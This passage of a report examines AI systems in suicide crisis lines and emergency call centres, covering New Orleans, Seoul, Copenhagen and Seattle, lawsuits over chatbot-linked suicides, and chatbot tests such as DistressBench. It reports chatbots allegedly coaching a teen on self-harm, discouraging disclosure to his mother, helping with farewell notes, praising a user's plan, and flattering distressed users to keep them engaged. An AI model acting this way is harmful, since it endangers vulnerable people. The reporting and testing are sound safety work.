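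The policy tells counsellors to work with the person and to use the least intrusive measure that will keep them safe, such as putting the means of suicide out of reach or getting a relative to come over. If the person can't or won't cooperate, the centre has to send emergency help even without consent. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied 491 imminent-risk calls at eight centres. Counsellors got the caller to help keep themselves safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about 25%.

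Centres also offer follow-up, usually a call within a few days. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2018) studied 550 people who received such calls and found that about 80% said the calls had helped at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. The study had no control group, and the people who agreed to an interview may have been the most grateful. Even so, a short call costs little, and few other interventions in this field have so many recipients who say they helped to keep them alive.

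These rules assume that a person is judging the risk. Someone who reaches a model or a questionnaire first may disclose a suicide plan several minutes before anyone with a duty to act on it sees it. The network can have the software alert a counsellor at once, or leave questions about suicide plans until a counsellor is there.

### The lawsuit over a death in Pennsylvania

In December 2026, two news reports described a lawsuit involving an automated system that had answered a suicidal man. WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (2026) reports that Lisa Zoroya sued in the Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas on behalf of her late husband, Anthony. The defendants are 988, the health system UPMC, Resolve Crisis Center, and Vibrant Emotional Health, which has run the 988 network.

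According to the lawsuit, Anthony Zoroya contacted 988 on 30 December 2024 and got an automated system instead of a trained counsellor. He answered its prompts and said he had access to his intended means of suicide. The system then connected him with a counsellor, and they communicated until he stopped responding. The lawsuit alleges that nobody arranged a wellness check or tried to follow up. He was found dead the next day. His widow accuses the defendants of negligence and seeks compensatory and punitive damages.

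Nicol (2026), in *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*, writes that an AI chatbot answered. The suit alleges that after the man explained how he was going to kill himself, the chatbot asked about his pain level and a survey. The two reports very probably describe the same case, because both concern a man from Allegheny County who died after an automated system answered him at 988, and they were published within a few days of each other. WPXI calls him a Gibsonia man and Nicol calls him a Munhall firefighter, but both places are in that county, so he could have lived in Gibsonia and served in Munhall.

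A court has not tested any of these allegations, and WPXI's report contains no response from the defendants.

### A chatbot or a questionnaire

The reports differ on what kind of software it was. "AI chatbot" suggests a language model that composes its replies, while "automated system" and "prompts" could describe a form. I think a form is more likely, though only the defendants' records can settle it. 988 tells people who text it that they will complete a short survey before they reach a counsellor, and its web chat also begins with one. A fixed list of questions would also explain why the software asked the person about his level of pain straight after he described a plan, because the next question comes up whatever the last answer was.

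A language model would need the kind of testing that Tessa's new feature never got, while a form can respond to an alarming answer only if its designers build in a rule for it. The rule could be that when someone reports having a plan and the means, the form stops, tells the person that a counsellor is coming, and puts them at the front of the queue. This would take little work and would spare people a question that sounds callous.

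According to the lawsuit, a human counsellor had taken over before he went silent. This may be the most important allegation, and calling the system an AI chatbot also distracts from it. If the account is accurate, the important questions are whether the counsellor could see his answers about means of suicide, and what the centre's staff did when he stopped replying. The counsellor's involvement distinguishes this case from the lawsuits against AI developers, in which no human had joined the conversation.

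### When the replies stop

When someone stops texting, it is hard to tell why. People stop because a parent walks in, the battery dies or they feel better, and some stop because they have begun to harm themselves. If a line sent the police every time, many people would get a frightening and needless visit, and some would never text again. The person can also be hard to find, because an area code doesn't show where they are. Even the newer location data is approximate, and the network doesn't use it for texts yet.

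A follow-up message has none of these drawbacks. The line can send one within minutes, try a phone call next, and leave the decision about emergency services to a supervisor who knows what the person said earlier. If someone worried about an exam goes quiet, they need a friendly message at most. If someone has described a plan and has the means at hand, silence should worry staff more, and the imminent-risk policy may then require them to send help.

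Software is well suited to part of this job. It can detect when a person hasn't replied for four minutes, check whether they mentioned a means of suicide, and alert the counsellor and a supervisor. A counsellor handling two or three conversations at once could easily miss the silence.

### What a waiting person gets

| Line | During the wait | Effect on the queue | If no counsellor is free |
|---|---|---|---|
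| Crisis Text Line | A model reads the opening messages | People it rates as high-risk move to the front | The person keeps waiting |
| Seoul's Maeumi, as planned | A chatbot supports the caller | None announced | The chatbot carries on |
| 109, under the 2026 plan | Staff check whether callers on hold are in urgent danger | Staff can identify urgent callers | The caller can choose to go to Lifeline |
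| 988 | A menu for calls, a short survey for texts and chats | Mainly determines which centre answers | English-language contacts go to a backup centre after about 2 or 5 minutes |

988's backup centres do the most for someone who can't reach a local counsellor, because they provide another person, but they are also the most expensive of these arrangements. Crisis Text Line's ranking is much cheaper and probably helps the people it identifies, though it disadvantages those it misses. A line could use both, and could add a chatbot for people who want to talk while they wait. A queueing model of AI-first helplines covers how such a chatbot changes waiting times for everyone else.

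Maeumi's place in this table is the least certain, because a chatbot can either cover a short wait or hide the lack of a counsellor. If 109 had put a chatbot on the line in early 2026 and counted its conversations as answered calls, much as Social Security counts automated calls as served, the answer rate could have risen from 48% to nearly 100% while the number of people reaching a counsellor stayed at 532 a day. Any line that uses a chatbot should count the time callers spend talking to it as waiting time.

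## AI that answers emergency and non-emergency calls: New Orleans, Seoul and Copenhagen

Emergency lines are short of staff too. The National Emergency Number Association, a professional body, sets the standard that American 911 centres should answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. No federal agency oversees how well centres perform. Type Investigations, a non-profit newsroom, requested records from more than 100 centres in and around the largest cities. Nearly half of the 68 that had supplied them missed the standard in 2025.

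| Centre | Period | Calls answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego police | July 2026 | 91% |
| Oakland | 2025 | 71% |
| Los Angeles police | 2025 | 64% |
| Kansas City police | 2025 | 56% |
| Oakland | 2023 | 42% |

The San Diego figure comes from the San Diego Police Department's *Dispatch Division 911 Report* (2026), and Type Investigations collected the others. In July 2023 Caitlin Ditta, who had given birth a few weeks earlier, began bleeding heavily at her home in Oakland. She and her husband repeatedly called 911 on two phones, but nobody answered.

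Between 2019 and 2022, about a quarter of the jobs in American 911 centres were vacant. Oakland's improvement since then is partly due to better recruitment, so software isn't the only remedy, but hiring is slow. Los Angeles police hired 144 trainee call-takers in 2024, and only 66 of them had fully qualified by the time the City of Los Angeles published *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026).

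The case for AI is that much of the work isn't urgent. In Arlington County, Virginia, calls about fire alarms and towed cars took up three hours of every shift, according to Kane in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. (A PSAP is a centre that answers 911 calls.) A centre can use software to handle such calls or to filter out repeated reports of the same incident.

### One crash, twenty calls

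The Orleans Parish Communication District answers 911 and 311, the number for city services and information, in New Orleans. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car crash brings 20 or more calls. Someone phoning about a heart attack has to wait behind those callers, because call takers don't know what a call is about until they answer it.

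Since autumn 2023 the district has used a voice agent from the software company Carbyne to deal with the repeats. The Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Someone has reported a crash, and the district has notified responders.
2. All the human call-takers are busy when another person calls from within 200 metres of the crash.
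3. The agent answers as New Orleans 911, gives the location of the crash and asks whether the caller is phoning about it.
4. If the caller says anything other than "yes", in any language, the call returns to the queue for a human.
5. If the caller says "yes", the agent replies that the district knows about the crash. Callers who were in it or have more information should stay on the line, and the others may hang up.

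The design is cautious because most misunderstandings send the caller to a person. It is weakest when the caller answers "yes". A driver who sees smoke coming from one of the cars can truthfully say yes, but then has to realise that the smoke is new information. Someone dazed by the crash may hear that help is coming and hang up.

Fasold estimates that the agent saves call-takers at least two hours a day, according to Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. An average 911 call to San Diego police lasts 134 seconds. At that length, two hours would cover about 54 of the more than a thousand calls New Orleans gets each day. Two hours is only a quarter of one person's eight-hour shift, and the agency is about 40% short of full staffing. But the agent saves this time when every call-taker is busy, so it helps more than saving two hours on a quiet night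 would.

On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Government Technology reports that the agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and that the attack was recorded as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. A human might have made the same first guess. It is more worrying that the agent took those calls at all, because the district says it only answers calls made near a crash that someone has already reported. There may have been an earlier crash nearby, or the rule may have been looser then. The district says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, and publishing those audits could show why the agent answered.

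The 311 agent, which the district trained on three years of calls, will provide information but won't be able to open repair requests. About half of 311 callers want only information. The district was still working on the tool in August 2026 and doesn't plan to announce when it goes live, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Fasold told Axios that "someone could die" from an AI error on 911, while an error on 311 is "an inconvenience".

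### What the newspaper corrected

In summer 2026 the Shreveport Times made New Orleans's AI system for 911 calls sound like a replacement for human call-takers. The table compares *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (Tyler, 2026) with its revised version, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026).

| | First version, dated 28 July | Revised version, 10 August |
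|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI will answer 911 calls "instead of a human" | "Limited AI use" could speed up responses |
| How long the district has used the tool | It is "currently testing" it | Two years |
| Which 911 calls | Surges of calls about one incident | Some calls, mainly about car crashes |
| Conditions | None given | All operators are busy, and the caller is within 200 metres of a reported crash |
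| 311 calls | AI began answering them in April | Claim removed |

The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories before the correction. On 11 August the Shreveport Times apologised for a story that "did not meet our editorial standards", according to the Orleans Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). The first version of the story contradicted its headline by explaining that callers who answered "no" would reach a human.

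The mistake alarmed residents, who phoned council members and the mayor's office. Someone who believes that no human will answer might also hesitate to call 911. The newspaper was at fault, but the district had made such confusion more likely because the agent doesn't tell callers that it is an AI. The agent had been in use for nearly three years, but many people probably learned about it from the incorrect headline.

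### How Ava takes a report

Several American call centres use Ava, a voice assistant from the Seattle company Aurelian, to answer their non-emergency numbers. A man in Salem, Oregon, for example, might reach Ava when he calls to complain about a neighbour's party.

Ava introduces itself as an automated assistant and asks why the caller is calling, according to TechRadar's *AI is coming to 911 dispatch centers*. It then asks follow-up questions and fills in a report. If the caller only needs a link, Ava can text it. Otherwise, the report goes to the right department or to a dispatcher. In Akron, Ohio, staff check the information Ava has gathered before officers respond, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*. In Florida, a supervisor also monitors live transcripts of the calls, according to the Volusia Sheriff's Office's *VSO deploying A.I. assistant for non-emergency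 calls* (2025).

Brian Carrara, who runs the centre that covers Salem, told Norcross (2026, *Have a non-emergency?*) that Ava transfers callers who say "dispatcher" three times and calls it can't handle. It transfers a call immediately if it detects a gunshot in the background. Carrara also said that Ava can detect anxiety in a voice and ask about it, which would be valuable if it works reliably, but he gave no figures.

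### When a minor call turns dangerous

Suppose a man calling to complain about a party hears a woman next door scream that someone has a knife. In Clark County, Washington, the AI system Ava would automatically transfer him to a human once he described this. The details it had already gathered would go with the call, so he wouldn't have to start again, according to *Meet AVA*, from the county's emergency communications agency, CRESA. This comes close to a warm handover.

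Arlington's system, built on Amazon's cloud services, was less well suited to a change like this. It told callers at the start to hang up and dial 911 if they had an emergency. It then matched their reason for calling to a list, offered to text them a link, and ended the call. Callers could opt out at several points, but that put them in the non-emergency queue, so the man would do better to hang up and dial 911, if he remembered the instruction.

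Saying "dispatcher" three times is also a poor way for someone in danger to reach a human. A woman whose violent partner has just walked in may go quiet or pretend to be talking to a friend. A good call-taker would suspect something was wrong, but Ava might not detect it, and the supervisor in Volusia sees only a transcript, perhaps one of several at once. Transferring callers the first time they say the word would give dispatchers a few unnecessary calls.

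The agencies mostly report how much work the software takes off their staff:

| Agency | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Willamette Valley Communications Center, which covers Salem | Ava handled 60.7% of calls in about the first month, against a target of 40% |
| Monterey County, California | AI resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) in April 2024 |
| San Diego County sheriff | AI diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from dispatchers in the first week |
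| Volusia County, Florida | Ava resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports |

NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US government page, gives the Monterey figures, and Industry Insider gives the San Diego figure. FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* attributes Volusia's 98.5% to the sheriff and the vendor. The rates are too far apart to measure the same thing. Like any containment rate, they may also count as successes callers who gave up and emergencies that the software treated as routine. Anoka County in Minnesota chose better measures for the pilot it began in May 2026, including how accurately the software classifies calls and how reliably it escalates emergencies, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Anoka County Launches AI Pilot to Screen Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

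It is also hard to tell how much these systems speed up 911. Volusia answered 93% of 911 calls within 10 seconds while it was testing Ava, but its announcement gives no earlier figure. Arlington received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. But over the same period it hired a contractor to take towing companies' notifications, which had accounted for 19,318 calls in 2022, or about 9,700 in half a year. So the contractor, rather than AI, may account for over 40% of the drop.

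### Seoul's call bot for 119

Seoul uses an AI agent to find callers who need help immediately, whereas New Orleans uses its agent to find calls that can wait. Seoul's fire and ambulance number, 119 (separate from the suicide line, 109), has 720 lines, but in a storm or a large fire people may call faster than staff can answer. Callers who couldn't get through used to hear a recording and wait.

Since March 2025, a call bot in Seoul has been able to talk to up to 240 waiting callers at once, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. It asks what has happened and where, classifies the report, and connects urgent callers to staff first. It also looks for similar reports from the same area, which can be an early sign of a spreading fire or a collapsed building, whereas New Orleans filters such calls out.

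In its first four months the bot took 11,434 reports and classified 2,250 of them (20%) as urgent. The announcement doesn't give an error rate. If only 1% of the other 9,184 reports were urgent, the bot made about 92 people who were in danger wait behind others. Some of them would have waited just as long under the old system, which ignored urgency, so the bot may still have been an improvement.

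The Seoul Metropolitan Government planned to extend the bot to some calls in normal times, with staff monitoring its answers live at first. It also said that a specialised agency, the Telecommunications Technology Association, would verify the system's reliability. That check should include reports the bot classified as not urgent, because the staff who take the urgent ones will notice false alarms but not the emergencies it missed.

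### The Copenhagen trial

The best evidence on AI and emergency calls comes from software that only advises the dispatcher. It monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises cardiac arrest can coach the caller through chest compressions, but it can be missed because a dying person may still gasp, and a frightened caller can easily describe that as breathing.

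In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software from the Danish company Corti on Copenhagen's emergency line. The software transcribed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. If the probability passed a set threshold, the software could alert the dispatcher on their main screen. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

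Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. The researchers randomised 5,242 of the flagged calls, showing dispatchers the alert in about half and hiding it in the rest. After they removed the false alerts and some other cases, such as callers who had already begun resuscitation, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
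|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began coaching the caller | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

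The trial's design is part of the explanation. It included only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those without help. The alerts could therefore raise recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of 10. By my rough calculation, their result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial shows that the alerts didn't greatly improve recognition, but a modest benefit is still possible.

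False alerts probably mattered too. More than four in five alerts were for people who weren't in cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to trust their own judgement. The software also didn't explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* A dispatcher who had just been told that the patient was breathing couldn't see which words had triggered the alert.

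The timing suggests that dispatchers worked as usual despite the alerts. They recognised a cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after seeing the alert, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained dispatchers more. They also note that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

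If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances overall, which might be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances. Dispatchers could send fewer if the alert instead prompted them to ask one more question about the patient's breathing before deciding how to respond.

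Later research hasn't settled the question. A 2024 review, *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine*, describes commercial systems of this kind as still investigational. A 2026 systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and getting help to the patient.

### Prompts that send people away

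Seattle's fire department, whose medical director, Michael Sayre, was a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, uses Corti's software for nearly the opposite purpose. Since December 2023, the software has monitored all of the city's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that nobody tells callers about the software.

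Transfers rose by 32%, less than the 50% Corti had announced. The prompts didn't make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, which Sayre had hoped they would. The department says dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

A wrong prompt in Seattle can leave a sick person waiting, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance unnecessarily. Seattle's normal ambulance response standards don't apply to callers on the nurse line. In 2022, before the live prompts began, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the line. She was later found dead in her apartment, and her estate is suing.

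The department has no figures on whether the software improves or worsens callers' outcomes. It also leaves the ambulance contractor to track transferred calls because, an official named Scoggins told FireRescue1, they are "now out of our system". In Copenhagen the researchers checked the alerts against a national register of cardiac arrests. Seattle could check how many transferred callers ended up in hospital within a day or two. I would want that number before accepting Sayre's suggestion to use the prompts on more serious calls.

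### Callers who are hard to understand

People in the most danger can be the hardest for all these systems to classify. They may be panicking, whispering so that an intruder doesn't hear them, or shouting over an engine. Both versions of Tyler's article warn that a strong accent makes errors more likely.

Calls in foreign languages are an exception, because software can help with them. Norma Torres, a member of Congress and former dispatcher, has described a girl who waited 20 minutes on hold for a Spanish speaker. The girl's uncle shot and killed her before Torres could answer. Ava works in 45 languages, and New Orleans uses machine translation until an interpreter joins the call. In the province around Seoul, the fire service uses AI to transcribe calls and interpret for foreign callers, according to Smart City Korea (2026).

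Whispering and noise are harder to handle, and it matters a lot what the system does when it can't make out the words. In New Orleans, anything but a "yes" sends the caller back to the queue for a human. When software ranks callers, as in Seoul, an unclear call should move up the queue. Otherwise, someone choking on smoke could end up behind a person who calmly reports a flooded road.

Human dispatchers make mistakes too, and in Copenhagen they missed more than a fifth of cardiac arrests. Without software, some callers may also get no answer at all, since more than 100,000 people who called Kansas City's police in 2025 waited a minute or longer. Emergency centres could compare software with dispatchers by testing it on recordings of past calls whose outcomes they know, including whispered and noisy ones, and counting the emergencies it misses.

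## General chatbots used as crisis lines: lawsuits, tests and laws

Many suicidal people write to ChatGPT, though OpenAI didn't build it as a crisis line. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still relied on that estimate. Applied to the 900 million users OpenAI now claims for ChatGPT, it gives about 1.35 million people a week.

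By comparison, 988's crisis centres averaged about 115,000 calls, texts and chats a week up to September 2025. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and one person may contact 988 several times.

The 0.15% estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the true share is 0.10%, and OpenAI's software finds all of those people but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. OpenAI would then report 0.15%, and a third of the people counted would be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, since it leaves out people who only hint at what they are planning. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures a lot.

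### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They claim ChatGPT coached him on self-harm methods, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. In September his father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate hearing that "we believe that Adam's death was avoidable", as quoted in Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025).

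Adam's parents say in their complaint that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt and offered to help with a farewell note. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody intervened. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. In October 2025 they added a claim that the company had weakened its suicide safeguards in the year before Adam died.

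OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, that he got around its safeguards, and that its terms didn't allow minors to use it without a parent's consent. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted. By the end of 2025, no court had decided between the two sides' accounts.

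Both the 377 flags and the 100 referrals could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and do harm in the next sentence. The number of referrals doesn't help OpenAI much. If a helpline volunteer gave a caller the same phone number 100 times while the caller got worse, a supervisor would ask why the volunteer hadn't tried anything else. The flags call for some caution too, because this kind of software also flags fiction and schoolwork, but 23 messages scoring above 90% were surely enough to justify a closer look.

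OpenAI's argument about misuse is weak for another reason. Its answer to the lawsuit called Adam's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable, among other things, a month after the company published the estimate of over a million such conversations a week. But that estimate came out after Adam died, so his parents would still have to show what OpenAI knew before then. Their hardest task is probably proving causation, because they have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would have prevented the death of a boy who was already suicidal.

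### Other cases

Megan Garcia had earlier sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeal court had considered the question.

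In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). By late August, OpenAI, Google and others faced multiple lawsuits over suicides, and Florida had separately sued OpenAI, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

The parents of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, chose not to sue. Months after her death, a friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation between her and a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her human therapist, her parents and her best friend hadn't known she was suicidal. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

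### Twenty-nine chatbots and the wrong phone numbers

Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes and can't show how chatbots usually respond, so researchers have tested chatbots with invented users. In August 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues published a test of 29 chatbots in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Twenty-four were meant for mental health, and five were general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers sent each one a series of messages that showed gradually increasing suicide risk, based on a standard clinical questionnaire.

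Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none of the chatbots' responses was adequate. The researchers rated 15 chatbots as marginal, meaning that they fell short without making things worse, and 14 as inadequate. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!" and asked to hear more about the plan. The user's message is harmless by itself, so the chatbot had apparently ignored the messages before it.

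Twenty-three chatbots suggested emergency help, but 18 of them first gave numbers for another country. Chatbots could easily avoid this mistake by asking where the person is. It is a serious mistake because someone who gets up the courage to call and can't get through may not try again.

The test used one script, and the software it covered is now well over a year old. The results apply more to the small mental health apps that people found in app stores in 2025 than to today's leading models.

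### What DistressBench measured

The TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The article is almost certainly based on *DistressBench* (2026), by Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *DistressBench* reported the same finding in the same month.

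Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and the clinician rewrote it and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the weight of the items its final reply satisfies, divided by the total. For example, a list might have four items: ask about immediate danger (20), name a crisis line (15), acknowledge what the person said (10) and avoid lecturing (5). A reply that does everything except name a crisis line gets 35 out of 50, or 70%. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote, and they agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

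The researchers tested 25 models:

| Company | Models and scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (88.4), Muse Spark 1.3 (84.9), Muse Glimmer 30B (80.6), Llama 4 Maverick (41.2) |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (78.5) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max (77.6), Qwen3.7 Plus (72.9) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra (76.4), Sol (73.6) and Luna (72.7), GPT-OSS 120B (63.7) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2P6 (75.2), Kimi K3 (73.4) |
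| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (71.6), Opus 4.8 (71.4), Fable 5 (69.4), Sonnet 5 (68.0) |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 (71.2) |
| DeepSeek | v4 Flash (69.7), v4 Pro (69.2) |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (68.9), 3.1 Pro (68.8), 3.5 Flash (66.9) |
| Mistral | Large (59.1), Large 3 (58.8) |

Meta's models took the first three places, and Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so an independent repeat would be useful. However, another Meta model came last, and a different set of judges produced almost the same ranking. The typical reply from the winner, Muse Spark 1.2, was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item on the list, but someone in a crisis may not read it all. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh.

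The breakdown by skill is more useful than the ranking.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

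The disclaimers deserve little weight, because the software that drafted the lists put one in every conversation whether or not a clinician would have thought of it. De-escalation is the important weakness, because calming a conversation down takes more than the kindness and avoidance of dangerous statements that companies have taught their models. The models also did little better when the user was closer to acting, averaging 70.0% for people planning self-harm and 71.9% for people already acting on it.

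### What "failing to refer" means

The finding that TIME reported rests on one number. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one item about getting help. An item could be as specific as a particular service or a step to make the person safer that night, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots leave a third of suicidal people without a phone number.

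Rein and colleagues read 200 of these conversations to see what was missing. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, including 77% where it named a crisis line or emergency service, and offered none in 5.5%. If every conversation outside this group offered a route, models left out human help completely in about 2% of the crises they recognised. In about another 4%, they mentioned help earlier but not in the final reply.

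Current models usually refer people somewhere, but often in general terms. "Please consider reaching out to a professional" isn't much use at two in the morning to someone who has no therapist. The DistressBench paper cites a separate test of ten general-purpose models, which also found them strongest at detection. None scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care.

Part of the gap may come from a disagreement between models and clinicians about what to say. The researchers showed models pairs of replies, only one of which met the clinicians' requirement. Models could nearly always identify that reply, but mostly didn't judge it the better message to send. When the missing item was about getting help, their responses included an explicit defense of leaving it out in 39% of cases. The models' judgments may be wrong, or some of the clinicians' replies may read like a form. Further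 training could teach a model to include the items, but clinicians would first have to settle which of them help.

It isn't settled whether a reply that scores higher is more likely to help a suicidal person. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the items on the list, against 58.2% for replies they wouldn't send. That difference is small, and clinicians hardly agreed with each other about which replies to send. A high score therefore shows only that a reply covers the list, and no test described here followed real users to see what happened to them.

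### Why long conversations are harder

A single message such as "I want to end my life" is the easiest case, and nearly every leading model now responds to it with concern and a phone number. Conversations that go on for months, as Sophie Rottenberg's did, are harder to handle.

The meaning of a request can depend on what the user said earlier. Somebody who asks for help with a letter to her sister may be planning a birthday surprise, but if she wrote last week that her family would be better off without her, the letter may be a suicide note. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress. Software that checks each message separately will miss the connection.

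A language model also bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has agreed with someone or played a character for 50 messages, it will most likely keep doing so. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The third difficulty is that even a low failure rate produces unsafe replies when there are many replies. If a model replies safely 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 200 is 87%. At 99.9%, it is still 18%. Real failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so fewer people would be affected than if failures were independent, but those people would get more than one bad reply.

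Most of the tests agree that length or subtlety hurts:

- The company Mpathic ran 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. The six models it tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).
- Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested chatbots with teenagers' accounts. They did fairly well in brief exchanges and "dramatically" worse in prolonged ones, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.
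- In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had just three user messages.

The last result is hard to interpret because the conversations may have been more difficult, and the scoring ignored any help the model had offered before its final reply. Rein and colleagues tried to find the point at which replies got worse, but gave up because clinicians rating individual turns agreed barely more often than chance. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Google model give bad replies. Eighteen ended in some violation, most often flattery or agreement that kept the person engaged. Because the testers were trying to cause violations in a single model, this result doesn't show what usually happens when a distressed person uses a chatbot.

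Chatbots don't always become less safe in long conversations. 404 Media describes a test with users who showed signs of delusion, in which the safer models, the newest GPT and Claude, became more cautious as the chats went on. OpenAI says its October 2025 update stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that the company chose because they were likely to go wrong. On OpenAI's broader test of difficult conversations about self-harm, the update raised compliance with the company's own rules from 77% to 91%. But clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so a model can follow the rules and still give an answer that many clinicians would reject.

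The largest of these tests comes from the non-profit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic people. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But they still often helped with farewell notes or suicide-related stories when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes while urging the user to seek support in the same reply, Axios reports. A reply that includes a crisis-line message can therefore still be unsafe, so someone has to read the whole reply to judge its safety.

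### From a classifier to a crisis-line message

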